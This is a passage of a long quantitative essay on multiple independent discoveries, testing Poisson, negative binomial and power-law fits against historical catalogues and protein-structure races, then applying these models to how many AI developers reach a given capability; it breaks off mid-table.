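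When the mean is low, differences in difficulty are harder to detect. The Prussian army corps had different death rates from horse kicks, as Bensman points out, yet their pooled figures still closely followed a Poisson distribution. If half of all potential discoveries had a μ of 0.5 and the other half had a μ of 0.9, the variance would be 0.74 instead of 0.70, and we would need a very long list to notice the difference. The nearly Poisson shape of Simonton's list is therefore weak evidence that discoveries are equally difficult. This may also be why varying the probability of success did not affect the multiplicities in Simonton's 1986 simulations, although variation between searchers would also have had no effect.

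The list is almost equally probable whether r is 0.5, 1 or 2, so we cannot use it to determine r. But the share of potential discoveries that nobody makes in the period is 86 per cent if r is 0.5, 78 per cent if r is 1 and 68 per cent if r is 2. The ordinary Poisson gives 47 per cent. Unequal difficulty always raises this share for a given average μ. If half of the apples had a μ of 2 and half were out of reach, the average would be 1 and 57 per cent would remain untouched, compared with 37 per cent on Price's tree. Simonton could have made a stronger case for failure by dropping the assumption that all discoveries are equally easy to find.

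### Contagion that is only apparent

The mathematicians Eggenberger and Pólya derived the same distribution in a different way in 1923, while studying deaths from smallpox in Switzerland. They imagined drawing a coloured ball from an urn, then returning it with another ball of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely next time, just as each case of smallpox makes further cases more likely.

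The probabilist William Feller noted in 1943 that the two models lead to the same formula. He called Eggenberger and Pólya's mechanism "true contagion", because each event changes the chances of later ones. He called Greenwood and Yule's "apparent contagion", because their workers' accidents were independent and clustered as a result of differences between the workers. Someone who has only counts that follow a negative binomial cannot tell which mechanism produced them.

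This allows another reading of Simonton's reply to Brannigan and Wanner. The contagious Poisson he fitted, with rate α + βk, is a negative binomial with r = α/β whenever β is positive. The small positive contagion he found in all three catalogues could therefore mean that each discovery slightly encouraged others, or that some discoveries were easier than others. The second seems more likely, since it is hard to see why one person's success would help someone who has not heard of it.

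### Li, Lin and Wu's citation study

Historians' lists are short, and a compiler has to recognise every case. Li and colleagues tried to find multiples automatically in a database of over 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, a number that scholars compute from the citations a paper receives. Let a be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite only its references. The index is

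D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

D runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later authors cite the paper but not the work it built on. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and the older work, and 20 cite only the older work, D is 0.4.

Li and colleagues argue that D mostly measures whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. A paper's references together have about 2.5 times as many citations as its most-cited reference. By their approximation, a paper can score above 0.2 only if it gets at least five eighths as many citations as that reference, and most papers get far fewer. Among the highest-scoring papers, 62 per cent shared a research field with the reference they displaced, compared with the 1.5 per cent expected from random pairing.

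They then selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those that displaced the same reference. They reasoned that two papers that displaced the same older paper probably answered the same question and could count as a doublet. They used the language model Llama 3.1 to identify the 624 multiples.

They plotted the multiplicities of these 624 cases alongside three other sets: Merton's 264, the 1,434 that they attribute to Simonton, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank, where they counted proteins as the same discovery if they were more than 50 per cent similar. They rejected the Poisson distribution because all four sets had a long tail, but still concluded that breakthroughs are "inevitable under the right intellectual conditions".

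The figure of 1,434 is difficult to trace. Li and colleagues cite Simonton's 1978 paper and one of Brannigan and Wanner's from 1983, but neither can contain multiples up to 1990. Simonton's list had 579 cases in 1979, and the copy that Brannigan and Wanner were using by 1981 had somewhat more than 600. Perhaps 1,434 is the number of discoverers rather than multiples. Simonton's multiples average 2.29 discoverers each, so 1,434 discoverers would make about 627 multiples, which is consistent with the size of that copy. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the year 1990, which may be a misprint for 1900. If the guess is right, the longest of the historical lists is less than half as long as the paper reports.

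### Whether papers that displace the same reference are multiples

Two papers can displace the same reference years apart. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection. If another paper had displaced Rayleigh's in 1940 with a better account of convection, the method would have grouped it with Lorenz's, although the two would have been 23 years apart and only Lorenz's would have been about chaos. Li and colleagues don't state a limit on how far apart the papers in a group may be. The language model may have removed such pairs, but the prompts in their supplement are for a different task, sorting papers into innovations of theory and of method.

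Even their examples are awkward. They cite Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both reworked Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, as a multiple, as most historians do. But in the caption to their main figure, Church and Turing are an example of one paper displacing another. Their other example is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model, so this is a poor example of independence.

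The method also misses some of the best-known multiples in physics. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that a single citation between co-discoverers can badly distort the index, D. Suppose that 100 later papers cite two co-discoverers' papers together and cite nothing older. Both papers then have a D of 1. But if one of them cites the other, all 100 later papers cite both the citing paper and one of its references, so the citing paper's D drops to −1.

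This has happened to real discoveries. In November 1974 two teams announced the J/ψ particle in the same issue of a journal and cited each other, which left their papers with scores of −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs cited François Englert and Robert Brout's paper on how particles acquire mass, and his own paper's score fell from 0.28 to −0.27. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude all four papers, so neither multiple would be in the data. Scientists who learn of a rival's result before publication usually cite it, so such cases are probably not rare.

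Kim and colleagues built a different detector, which looks for papers that later work uses in the most similar way. Among physics papers from the same year, it found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked 80 highly cited papers by hand and judged that 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. That left 34 of the 80, or 43 per cent, as discoveries made independently by different researchers. Any count based on papers will record two articles by one team as a doublet unless someone checks the authors' names.

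Li and colleagues' paper seems to have drawn no published reply. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), by the same three researchers, repeats part of the work with another database, OpenAlex. With almost the same thresholds and the same years, 49,077 papers qualified, nearly four times as many as before. Turing's paper, which had only just passed with a score of 0.22, now scored 0.71. Of the papers that qualified, 52 per cent shared a field with the reference they displaced. This is still far above chance, and two papers can address the same question under different field labels, but many groups may have members with little in common.

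A simpler problem is the paper's subtitle, which claims that breakthroughs "Are Multiple, Not Singular". If the 624 multiples had as many members on average as Merton's, they would contain about 1,600 of the 12,564 papers, or 13 per cent. Even with five members each, they would contain only a quarter. By the paper's own measure, then, most breakthroughs were singletons. The index misses some twins, and Merton would say that publication forestalled many others, but Li and colleagues do not make that argument, and their counts could not support it.

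### Comparing the power law with a negative binomial

These problems concern the 624 new cases. The long tail in Merton's list does not depend on the disruption index, and a Poisson distribution certainly does not fit that list. But Li and colleagues compared the power law only with the Poisson, and they report neither an exponent nor a test of fit. The poor fit of the Poisson, which assumes equal difficulty, does not show that a power law is correct, because a negative binomial also has a long tail.

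The fit of a negative binomial to Merton and Barber's list improves steadily as r falls towards zero. In the limit, the distribution becomes the logarithmic series, which R. A. Fisher used for the butterflies of Malaya. The next table gives the expected counts under the logarithmic series with q = 0.50.

| Multiplicity | Merton and Barber | Poisson | Negative binomial | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
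| 2 | 179 | 156.4 | 171.4 | 185.9 |
| 3 | 51 | 72.9 | 56.8 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 17 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Chi-squared | | 51.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Allowing for unequal difficulty removes most of the misfit. The negative binomial's chi-squared of 6.3 is tolerable, since chance would produce a larger one in 4 to 10 per cent of lists, depending on whether we count r as a fitted parameter. The power law has a lower chi-squared because it predicts the right total for the last row, but it spreads those cases over very high multiplicities, whereas eight of the 11 are sextuplets. If we use the exact multiplicity of every case instead of pooling the largest, the list is almost three times as probable under the negative binomial as under the power law, which is too small a difference to choose between them.

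Simonton's 579 cases are more useful for this purpose. The power law fits them badly, with a chi-squared of 15, compared with 1.4 for a negative binomial with r = 1 and 1.7 for the logarithmic series. Of the three distributions, only the negative binomial fits both lists reasonably well.

A long enough list would show whether the power law or the negative binomial fits better, because their predictions diverge for multiples with many discoverers. Fitted to Merton and Barber's list, the power law predicts 2.7 cases with ten or more discoverers and the negative binomial predicts 0.2. The list has none. For 1,434 multiples with the same proportions, the predictions would be 15 and 1. Anyone who has the larger sets could make this comparison quickly.

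### What a long tail implies about inevitability

A long tail cannot establish the claim in the title of Li and colleagues' main figure, that multiple discoveries "are not independent". The 50 easy apples produced a long tail without any picker influencing another, and Feller's point about apparent contagion applies to power laws as well. If μ follows a power law among the easiest discoveries, so will the largest multiplicities, even if every searcher works alone. The tail is evidence that chances are unequal or linked, and deciding which requires other information, such as who had read what.

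Chance can still explain multiple discoveries if some discoveries are easier to find than others. In the mixed tree, 79 per cent of the multiples are still hard apples, and 45 per cent of the hard apples remain untouched. The large multiples show that a few discoveries were easy, but they are little evidence about the rest.

The same tree also contains 50 easy apples that Merton would recognise as nearly inevitable. Each has a μ of 4.8, which gives a 99 per cent chance that somebody will grasp it within the period. If "ripe" means having a high μ, then ripe discoveries are nearly certain to be made, and Merton's list contains some. A strict believer in the zeitgeist, such as Kroeber, might say that every discovery is either ripe or impossible at a given time. Without forestalling, the counts rule this out, because discoveries with such a high μ produce far too few doublets, and most doublets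 would have to come from discoveries that could easily have gone unmade.

Suppose again that one discoverer is certain and that the mean number of other discoverers, ν, varies because some problems attract many more rivals than others. If ν follows a gamma distribution with a very small r, we expect 177 doublets, 51 triplets, 20 quadruplets, 8 quintuplets and 8 larger multiples. Merton and Barber's list has 179, 51, 17, 6 and 11, which gives a chi-squared of 2.5. With forestalling, the strict view that nobody ever misses a discovery therefore fits the list about as well as the power law does.

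So the shape of the curve does not support Li and colleagues' case for inevitability, but their historical argument does not depend on it. They reason that if Turing had never lived, we would have Church's version of the result, and science would have advanced anyway. This is plausible for that pair, and it counts against the idea that the result depended on one genius. *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* (Tambolo and Cevolani, 2021) uses the term "inevitabilist insight" for the intuition behind such arguments, that results reached twice in some sense force themselves upon us. But each multiple shows only that its own discoverers had substitutes. Extending the conclusion to singletons requires assuming that they resemble multiples, which is false if difficulty varies. In the mixed tree, 21 per cent of the multiples are easy apples, compared with 0.6 per cent of the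 singletons.

The difference matters for Li and colleagues' view that funding shapes how and when breakthroughs happen rather than whether they do. Halving the number of pickers on the mixed tree raises the share of easy apples that nobody picks from 1 to 9 per cent. Among the hard apples, the share rises from 45 to 67 per cent, so another 210 of them stay on the tree, at least until the next round.

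## What the catalogues leave out

A case reaches a catalogue only if historians remember its discoverers, a compiler comes across it, and the compiler decides that everyone involved found the same thing. Each step can change the counts. The changed counts can still look like a Poisson distribution, so a good fit does not show that the catalogue's counts are accurate.

### Forgotten discoverers

Suppose that historians remember each discoverer with probability q, independently of the others. Each searcher makes the discovery with probability p, so the probability that a searcher makes it and is remembered is pq. With n searchers, the mean number of recorded discoverers is npq, or qμ. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the recorded counts follow a Poisson distribution with this mean.

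For example, send 2,000 pickers to the tree with 1,000 apples, so that μ is 2, and let historians forget half of them.

| Hands on an apple | Actual apples (μ = 2) | Recorded apples (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 368 |
| 1 | 271 | 368 |
| 2 | 271 | 184 |
| 3 | 180 | 61 |
| 4 | 90 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 53 | 4 |

The recorded column is exactly what Price expected from 1,000 pickers. A historian would conclude from it that 368 apples remained on the tree, although the pickers had missed only 135. They had grasped the other 233, but nobody remembered the pickers who did.

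A true μ of 4.6 makes discovery nearly certain, but it would give a fitted μ of 1 if historians remembered only 22 per cent of discoverers. That is a lot of forgetting, though nobody has measured the share remembered in the historical catalogues.

Historians have also studied some discoveries much more closely than others. If q differs between discoveries, so does qμ, and the counts become overdispersed, just as they do when some discoveries are easier than others. A long list of discoverers may mean that a discovery was easy, or only that many people have written about its history.

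### Cases that are easy to find

According to Merton, the historical record contains "thousands of instances" of independent duplication, so lists of a few hundred leave out most of them. Large multiples are probably more likely to be included. Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks, and a quintuplet can turn up in the papers of five people, but a doublet in those of only two. If a compiler reads a small share of such papers, the chance of finding a case is roughly proportional to the number of discoverers.

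To see the effect, multiply each Poisson probability by k and divide by μ so that the total is 1 again:

k × P(k)/μ = μ^(k−1) e^(−μ)/(k − 1)!

This is the shifted Poisson distribution, with μ in place of ν. Suppose a compiler finds 10 per cent of the singletons on Price's tree, 20 per cent of the doublets, 30 per cent of the triplets, and so on. The list will have about 37 singletons, 37 doublets, 18 triplets, 6 quadruplets and 2 larger multiples. Multiples make up 63 per cent of the list but only 42 per cent of the apples that anybody grasped.

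The compiler's reading habits produce the same shifted Poisson that we earlier derived by assuming that somebody was certain to make every discovery, but here 37 per cent of the apples remain unpicked. Simonton's list gives a ν of 0.53. If we interpret this as the value of μ under the same selection effect, 59 per cent of potential discoveries went unmade in the period.

The bias could be steeper. A compiler who works from priority disputes needs a pair of rivals, and a triplet contains three pairs and a quadruplet six. If the chance of listing a case is proportional to its number of pairs, the number of discoverers beyond the first two in the listed cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Simonton's multiples average 0.29 discoverers beyond the first two, so μ would be 0.29 instead of the 0.76 we get by assuming that every multiple is equally likely to be listed.

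### One discovery or several

Compilers must also decide whether related findings are one discovery or several. If a compiler merges two discoveries that each have a Poisson number of discoverers with mean μ, the merged discovery has a Poisson number with mean 2μ. Merging Price's apples in pairs gives 500 pairs with a μ of 2, and only 14 per cent of the pairs have no hands on them. If the compiler instead splits every apple in two and assigns each hand to one half at random, there are 2,000 halves with a μ of 0.5, and 61 per cent of them have no hands on them.

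The pickers do the same thing in every version, yet the share of discoveries that nobody made is 14, 37 or 61 per cent. We can't give μ a value until we define what counts as one discovery.

In practice compilers will merge some findings and not others, and a little of this merging is enough to produce a long tail. If we merge 120 of the 1,000 apples into 20 groups of six and leave the other 880 alone, we expect 163 doublets, 56 triplets, 16 quadruplets, 6 quintuplets and 12 larger multiples, which is close to the split in Merton and Barber's list. We can choose the number and size of the groups to suit the list, so this match is not evidence that Merton and Barber merged anything. But headings like "the steamboat" are broad enough to cover several inventions, and such headings could produce the long tail even if every discovery were equally easy.

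### A field that counts its singletons

If μ is 1, 42 per cent of the discoveries that people make should be multiples. The other Poisson fits to the catalogues imply between 31 and 54 per cent. To test these figures, we need a sample that includes singletons. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, comes closest to providing one.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the dates in the Protein Data Bank to find races between teams. The bank keeps a deposit confidential until the team publishes, usually two to six months later, or for a year if the team never publishes. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which a second team deposited its structure of a protein before the bank released the first one. The second team must therefore have finished without seeing the winner's structure.

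In one such race, a team in Irvine, California, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited the same structure a week later. The bank released the Irvine structure on 19 June. The Leiden team learned of that structure while their paper was under review and added a note that the two results were essentially identical.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects in their sample. Clancy gives 2.9 per cent as the share of proteins with independent discoverers, but in the published article that figure is the share of deposits that lost a race. Both it and the μ of 0.06 that follows from it are too low for our purpose, because most of the deposits are later structures of proteins already solved.

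A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), has a better denominator because it counts only the first structure of each protein, 20,434 in all. About 7 per cent of these were in a race, or 7.7 per cent excluding the publicly funded groups that set out to cover many kinds of protein and care less about priority. These shares correspond to a μ of about 0.15. The gap between the catalogues and the proteins is therefore smaller than Clancy's figure suggests, but 42 per cent is still more than five times as high as either share.

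The number of racing projects depends on which proteins are treated as the same. Hill and Stein (2024) include any two whose amino-acid sequences are at least 50 per cent similar. When they repeat the analysis for identical sequences only, in the online appendix to *Scooped!*, 1,178 of the 3,279 racing projects remain. They also ignore later deposits that share an author with the winner, so that one team's series of structures is not counted as a multiple.

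Forgetting, by contrast, is a small problem here. Teams later published 85 per cent of the structures that another team had reported first, so a historian using only journals would miss about one in seven of these later findings.

### The rivals who had not finished

Hill and Stein's main count leaves out some genuine multiples. They wanted to measure what a team loses by coming second, so they dropped ties and near-ties, including pairs of papers that a journal published side by side. Their article doesn't give the number of ties.

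They also studied teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet made a deposit when a rival's structure came out. Among the races with usable dates there were 1,778 such teams, almost twice the 979 recorded losers, which had made their deposits in time. The teams without a deposit are probably the closest match anyone has found to Merton's forestalled discoverers. If we counted them all as independent, roughly 20 per cent of first structures would be multiples.

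But the teams that had not yet made a deposit were no longer independent by the time they finished. Their structures came out on average 2.1 years after the winner's, compared with about four months for teams that had already made a deposit. They were more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, and they more often added further proteins or discussed the protein's function. Some of them, in effect, turned their half of a doublet into a different discovery, which a bibliography would list as a singleton.

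Even this count includes only teams that deposited a structure. It misses teams that collected their data but gave up after reading the rival's paper, and teams that were still trying to grow their crystals. The share of first structures with a serious rival was therefore higher than 20 per cent, but we can't say by how much.

### What scientists report

Surveys offer a rougher check on other fields. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) describes them as a national random sample from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In *Competition in Science* (1974), Hagstrom reported that more than 60 per cent had seen another scientist publish their discovery first at least once, but only 1.2 per cent reported this for their current projects. Assuming that the average project is half finished, Clancy doubles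 the latter figure and estimates a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project.

At 2.5 per cent per project, the two answers agree only if a scientist has had about 40 projects, which would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one such loss. That seems a lot for an average respondent. With 20 projects, the risk would have to be about 5 per cent per project. The 2.5 per cent estimate may be too low because scientists who lose a race often drop the project, so it is no longer current. Both 2.5 and 5 per cent are closer to the protein data than to 42 per cent.

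Clancy also describes Painter and colleagues' study of new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 terms that later papers reused, 197, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. This percentage somewhat overstates independent discovery, since some of those papers may share an author.

Scientists expect far more competition than this. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to publish first between the submission and publication of a very promising project. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the actual rate was about 3 per cent for all deposits and 8 per cent for a group chosen to resemble the project in the question. Some of the biologists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap. Still, the gap is a reason to discount Merton's argument from scientists' anxiety about priority, because scientists who fear a rival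 usually don't have one.

### Why the catalogues imply so many multiples

The next table gives the share of multiples among discoveries that somebody made. The first six rows are extrapolated from catalogues, and the last three come from samples that include singletons.

| Basis of the estimate | Share that are multiples |
|---|---|
| Price's μ of 1 | 42% |
| Simonton's list, ordinary Poisson | 33% |
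| Simonton's list, large multiples easier to find | 24% |
| Simonton's list, unequal difficulty (r = 1) | 22% |
| Simonton's list, cases found through pairs of rivals | 14% |
| Merton and Barber's list, power law | 11% |
| First structures of proteins | 7–8% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine | up to 5.6% |
| Hagstrom's survey, per project | 2.5–5% |

An obvious explanation for the gap is that catalogues contain famous discoveries, and more people pursue discoveries that seem likely to become famous. Hill and Stein tested this for proteins. They predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only what scientists could have known before anybody solved it, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. More than 10 per cent of the most promising proteins were in races, compared with less than 6 per cent of the least promising. Hagstrom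 likewise found that often-cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race.

So the effect exists, but among proteins it is much too small to close the gap. A rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a μ of about 0.2. The comparison somewhat understates how much the explanation could account for, because the predictions captured just 18 per cent of the variation in citations, and the calculus differs more from an ordinary theorem than a promising protein does from a dull one. On the other hand, compilers choose famous discoveries with hindsight, and Clancy points out that a discovery whose importance nobody foresaw will have attracted few searchers, however famous it became.

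The difference affects whether discoveries are inevitable. Clancy estimates that if the chance of somebody else publishing a given idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, more than half of such ideas would still be unpublished 20 years after their discoverer abandoned them. At 10 per cent a year, only 12 per cent would be. Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable could therefore hold for those that many researchers are pursuing, but not for most others.

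A second explanation is that compilers went looking for multiples, which would distort μ only if they favoured large multiples over small ones, or fields with many multiples over fields with few. The fits already allow for the missing singletons. The table shows that a bias towards large multiples could lower the figure for Simonton's list from 33 per cent to 24 or even 14.

The extrapolation itself may also be at fault. The protein data allow a direct test, because we can leave out the singletons and try to estimate how many there were. The 1,611 races had 3,279 entrants, or 2.035 per race. Matching this mean gives a μ of about 0.11 and implies that 5 per cent of solved proteins were multiples. The article also states that 5.6 per cent of races had three or more competitors, which is hard to reconcile with those totals. If that percentage is correct, the mean must be at least 2.056, and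 the estimate rises to 8 per cent. The observed figure of 7 to 8 per cent lies within the range of these estimates.

The ordinary Poisson extrapolation therefore works fairly well in the one field where we can check it. Li and colleagues report a long tail in the 880 multiples they took from the same source. But if we assign one losing team to each of Hill and Stein's races, only 57 losing teams are left over, so any tail in Hill and Stein's data must be thin.

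This success may not carry over to the catalogues. Solving one protein is much like solving another, and nine in ten are solved with the same technique. Discoveries on a list that runs from sunspots to the calculus can differ far more in difficulty, and such differences produce more singletons than an ordinary Poisson distribution predicts. If we allow for unequal difficulty and also assume that compilers find cases through pairs of rivals, Simonton's list implies that only 9 per cent of discoveries are multiples. That is nearly the figure for proteins, and we can reach it without assuming that fame has any special effect.

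Nobody has shown that compilers worked in this way, so the calculation does not settle the matter. It does show that the figure of 42 per cent depends on a particular curve and on the assumption that compilers were even-handed. The figure is therefore not a safe estimate for science in general.

### What a fair sample would need

To get a fair sample, a historian would choose discoveries without regard to how many people made them, and only then look for rivals. The historian could draw 100 at random from Simonton's tabulation of 12,761 major contributions and search equally hard for other discoverers of each. About 42 should be multiples if the Poisson fit with a μ of 1 is right about major discoveries, but only seven or eight if major discoveries resemble proteins. Even a rather careless search could be enough to tell which is right. Because the contributions are all major, the result would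 also test the explanation from fame.

The historian would have to write down beforehand what counts as the same discovery and how much time may separate two discoverers. Otherwise it would be too easy to treat two findings as the same discovery when they only nearly meet the criteria. Ties should also stay in the data.

Two historians working separately could also estimate how many discoverers have been overlooked. Suppose one finds 60 rival discoverers, the other finds 50, and 30 names appear on both lists. The second historian has found half of the first one's names, so q for the second search is about 0.5 and the total is about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if both historians tend to find the same well-known people, and it can't include anyone who left no trace.

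Abandoned projects are harder to trace, and they matter most for Merton's claim about forestalled discoverers. The Protein Data Bank records an abandoned project only if the team had already made a deposit. Applications for time at the X-ray facilities might reveal some of the others, since a team has to apply before it has any data. In other fields, researchers could follow open problems from the start and ask each team that stopped or changed direction whether a rival's paper was the reason.

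## What each reading predicts for AI developers

Merton complained that the record of science rarely shows how many people were looking for a discovery. We know more about advanced AI, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and outsiders can give all of those models the same test and see which ones fail. We can therefore estimate n and count the failures that every catalogue of multiples leaves out.

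The quantity to predict is the number of developers that reach a specified capability within a specified period. The capability must be precise, such as a particular score on a fixed exam. "Expert-level reasoning" is too vague, because whoever compiles the results could later choose whether to group them as one achievement or split them into several. A company that only licenses another developer's model is not counted.

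The length of the window matters just as much. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads. The second country followed within about four months in three of the races and took three to five years in the others. A six-month window would give three doublets and three singletons, and a six-year window would give six doublets.

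The window's start date also matters. If the window opens at the first success, the count is always at least one, and we lose the cases in which nobody succeeds. We keep those cases if we fix the start date in advance.

### Six developers

With so few developers, we need the binomial distribution rather than the Poisson. Suppose that six developers each have a one in six chance of reaching a capability this year, so we expect one to reach it. If they are independent, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of them does. When at least one developer reaches it, only one does in 60 per cent of cases, two do in 30 per cent, and three or more do in 9 per cent.

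Now suppose success depends on one shared cause, such as a new chip that all six developers need and that guarantees they succeed. If the chip has a one-in-six chance of appearing this year, the average number of successes is still one, but the actual number is always zero or six.

A believer in the zeitgeist might instead say that the capability is ripe and that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of reaching it. Then all six developers reach it 53 per cent of the time, exactly five do 35 per cent of the time, and the average number is 5.4.

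After a year in which all six succeeded, we could not tell whether the capability was ripe or the shared cause happened to occur. If success depends on the shared cause, five years in six would pass without a success, compared with one in a million if the capability is ripe. Anyone who keeps testing the models and records the years without a success could soon distinguish the two explanations.

### Partly shared chances

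AI developers are somewhere between full independence and a single shared cause. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, train on much of the same public text, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. We should then expect more developers near the frontier and a closer race.

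To model partial correlation, let all six developers have the same chance p in a given case, but let p vary from case to case. If p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters a and b, the number of arrivals follows a beta-binomial distribution:

P(k) = [6!/(k!(6 − k)!)] × B(k + a, 6 − k + b)/B(a, b)

where B(x, y) is Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The average of p is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two developers is 1/(a + b + 1). With a at 0.5 and b at 2.5, each developer still has one chance in six, but the correlation is 0.25. If we learn that one particular developer has arrived, the chance that another has too rises from 17 to 37.5 per cent.

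| Developers arriving, if any do | Independent | Correlation of 0.25 | One shared cause | 90% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 9% | 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% | 0 | 35% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 2% | 100% | 53% |
| Chance that nobody arrives | 33% | 52% | 83% | one in a million |

A modest correlation between developers makes five or six arrivals about 60 times as common as they would be if the developers were independent. It also raises the chance that nobody arrives, because the developers tend to fail together too.

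Twenty capabilities, each reached by at least one developer, would be enough for a rough test. If the developers were independent, we would expect three or more of them to reach about two of the 20 capabilities. With a correlation of 0.25, we would expect about six such capabilities. As with the historical catalogues, though, an excess of large multiples could also mean that some capabilities are easier than others.

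### Copies of similar models

If AI systems do more of the research, the number of searchers will grow greatly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems do expert-level research for about what they cost to run today, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues also warn that the additional researchers might duplicate one another's work.

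A small experiment in parallel search suggests that the duplication could be serious. In *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design*, Cazenave (2026) ran 100 copies of a program that looks for RNA sequences that fold into a given shape. If one search has a 20 per cent chance of success in a day, the chance that at least one of ten independent searches succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Cazenave found that this formula worked well for easy puzzles but badly for hard ones, where the copies arrived at the same partial designs and got stuck on the same faults.

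We can quantify the loss with a beta-binomial model. If each search still has a 20 per cent chance of success but the correlation between searches is 0.25, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only 64 per cent. With a hundred searches it is 90 per cent, hardly better than with ten independent searches.

Sharing results helped in Cazenave's experiment. On one hard puzzle, copies that built on one another's best designs took 28 minutes to get as close to the target as separate copies did in five hours. The shared designs then became nearly identical, so Cazenave added rules to keep out designs that failed in the same way. A developer can coordinate its own copies like this, but rival developers usually cannot coordinate with each other. Price's apple pickers could likewise have shared out the apples if they had been able to see.

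It is harder to say how alike different developers' models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and one suggested cause is overlapping training data. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happen and two forecasters choose unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86.

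*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more informative measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or basic architecture. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so accurate models may agree on them without having copied anything. Whatever the reason, two developers whose models make the same mistakes will tend to follow the same false leads.

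Repeated sampling from one AI model has a similar problem. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI discovery to show that easy results keep recurring while new ones become rarer. If the difficulty of the results follows a power law with an exponent of 2, finding ten times as many distinct results takes about 100 times as many attempts. Retraining the AI model on its own early finds can make some results that it could once have reached so improbable that it never finds them.

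It is less clear whether AI narrows research in practice. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports a study of papers from 1980 to 2025. In that study, scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent. The paper also cites newer work by Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, moved basic research towards proteins whose structures were unknown. A shared tool can therefore spread scientists' work across more topics if it is most useful where they know least.

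### One insight or many small steps

Independent developers can also arrive close together without any shared cause. It depends on how many separate advances the capability requires.

Suppose six equal developers each take three years on average to reach a capability. If it depends on a single insight that could come at any moment, the second developer arrives on average about seven months after the first, and the sixth nearly seven years after the first. If it instead requires 100 small steps of equal average length, fast and slow steps largely cancel out, so the second developer arrives about two months after the first, and all six arrive within about nine months of each other.

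When an advance takes many small steps, a developer's chance of success in a given year is close to zero at first and then rises to near certainty. A historian would then say that the time was ripe. Such a rise is probably the most natural explanation for the 90 per cent chances in the last column of the table, and it doesn't assume that the spirit of the times affects the developers.

The number of steps also determines how much a larger budget is worth. Suppose one developer works 10 per cent faster than each of its five rivals. Its chance of finishing first rises only from 17 to 18 per cent if success takes a single insight, but to about 40 per cent if it takes 100 steps. Bostrom similarly argues in his paper on openness that a developer's advantage grows more than proportionally with its size if it has to make every discovery in-house. If the methods are public and only one insight is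 missing, a developer's chance of finding it is roughly proportional to its size.

### Developers who follow

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer works alone. In science, news of a discovery tends to stop others from searching for it, because most of the credit goes to whoever was first. News of an AI capability can instead encourage other developers, because it shows that the capability is possible and the second company to build a useful system can still sell it.

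The difference this makes is large. Let five rivals each have an average rate of 0.25 arrivals a year after the first developer succeeds.

| Effect of the news | Further arrivals expected within a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals stop after a month | 0.1 | 10% |
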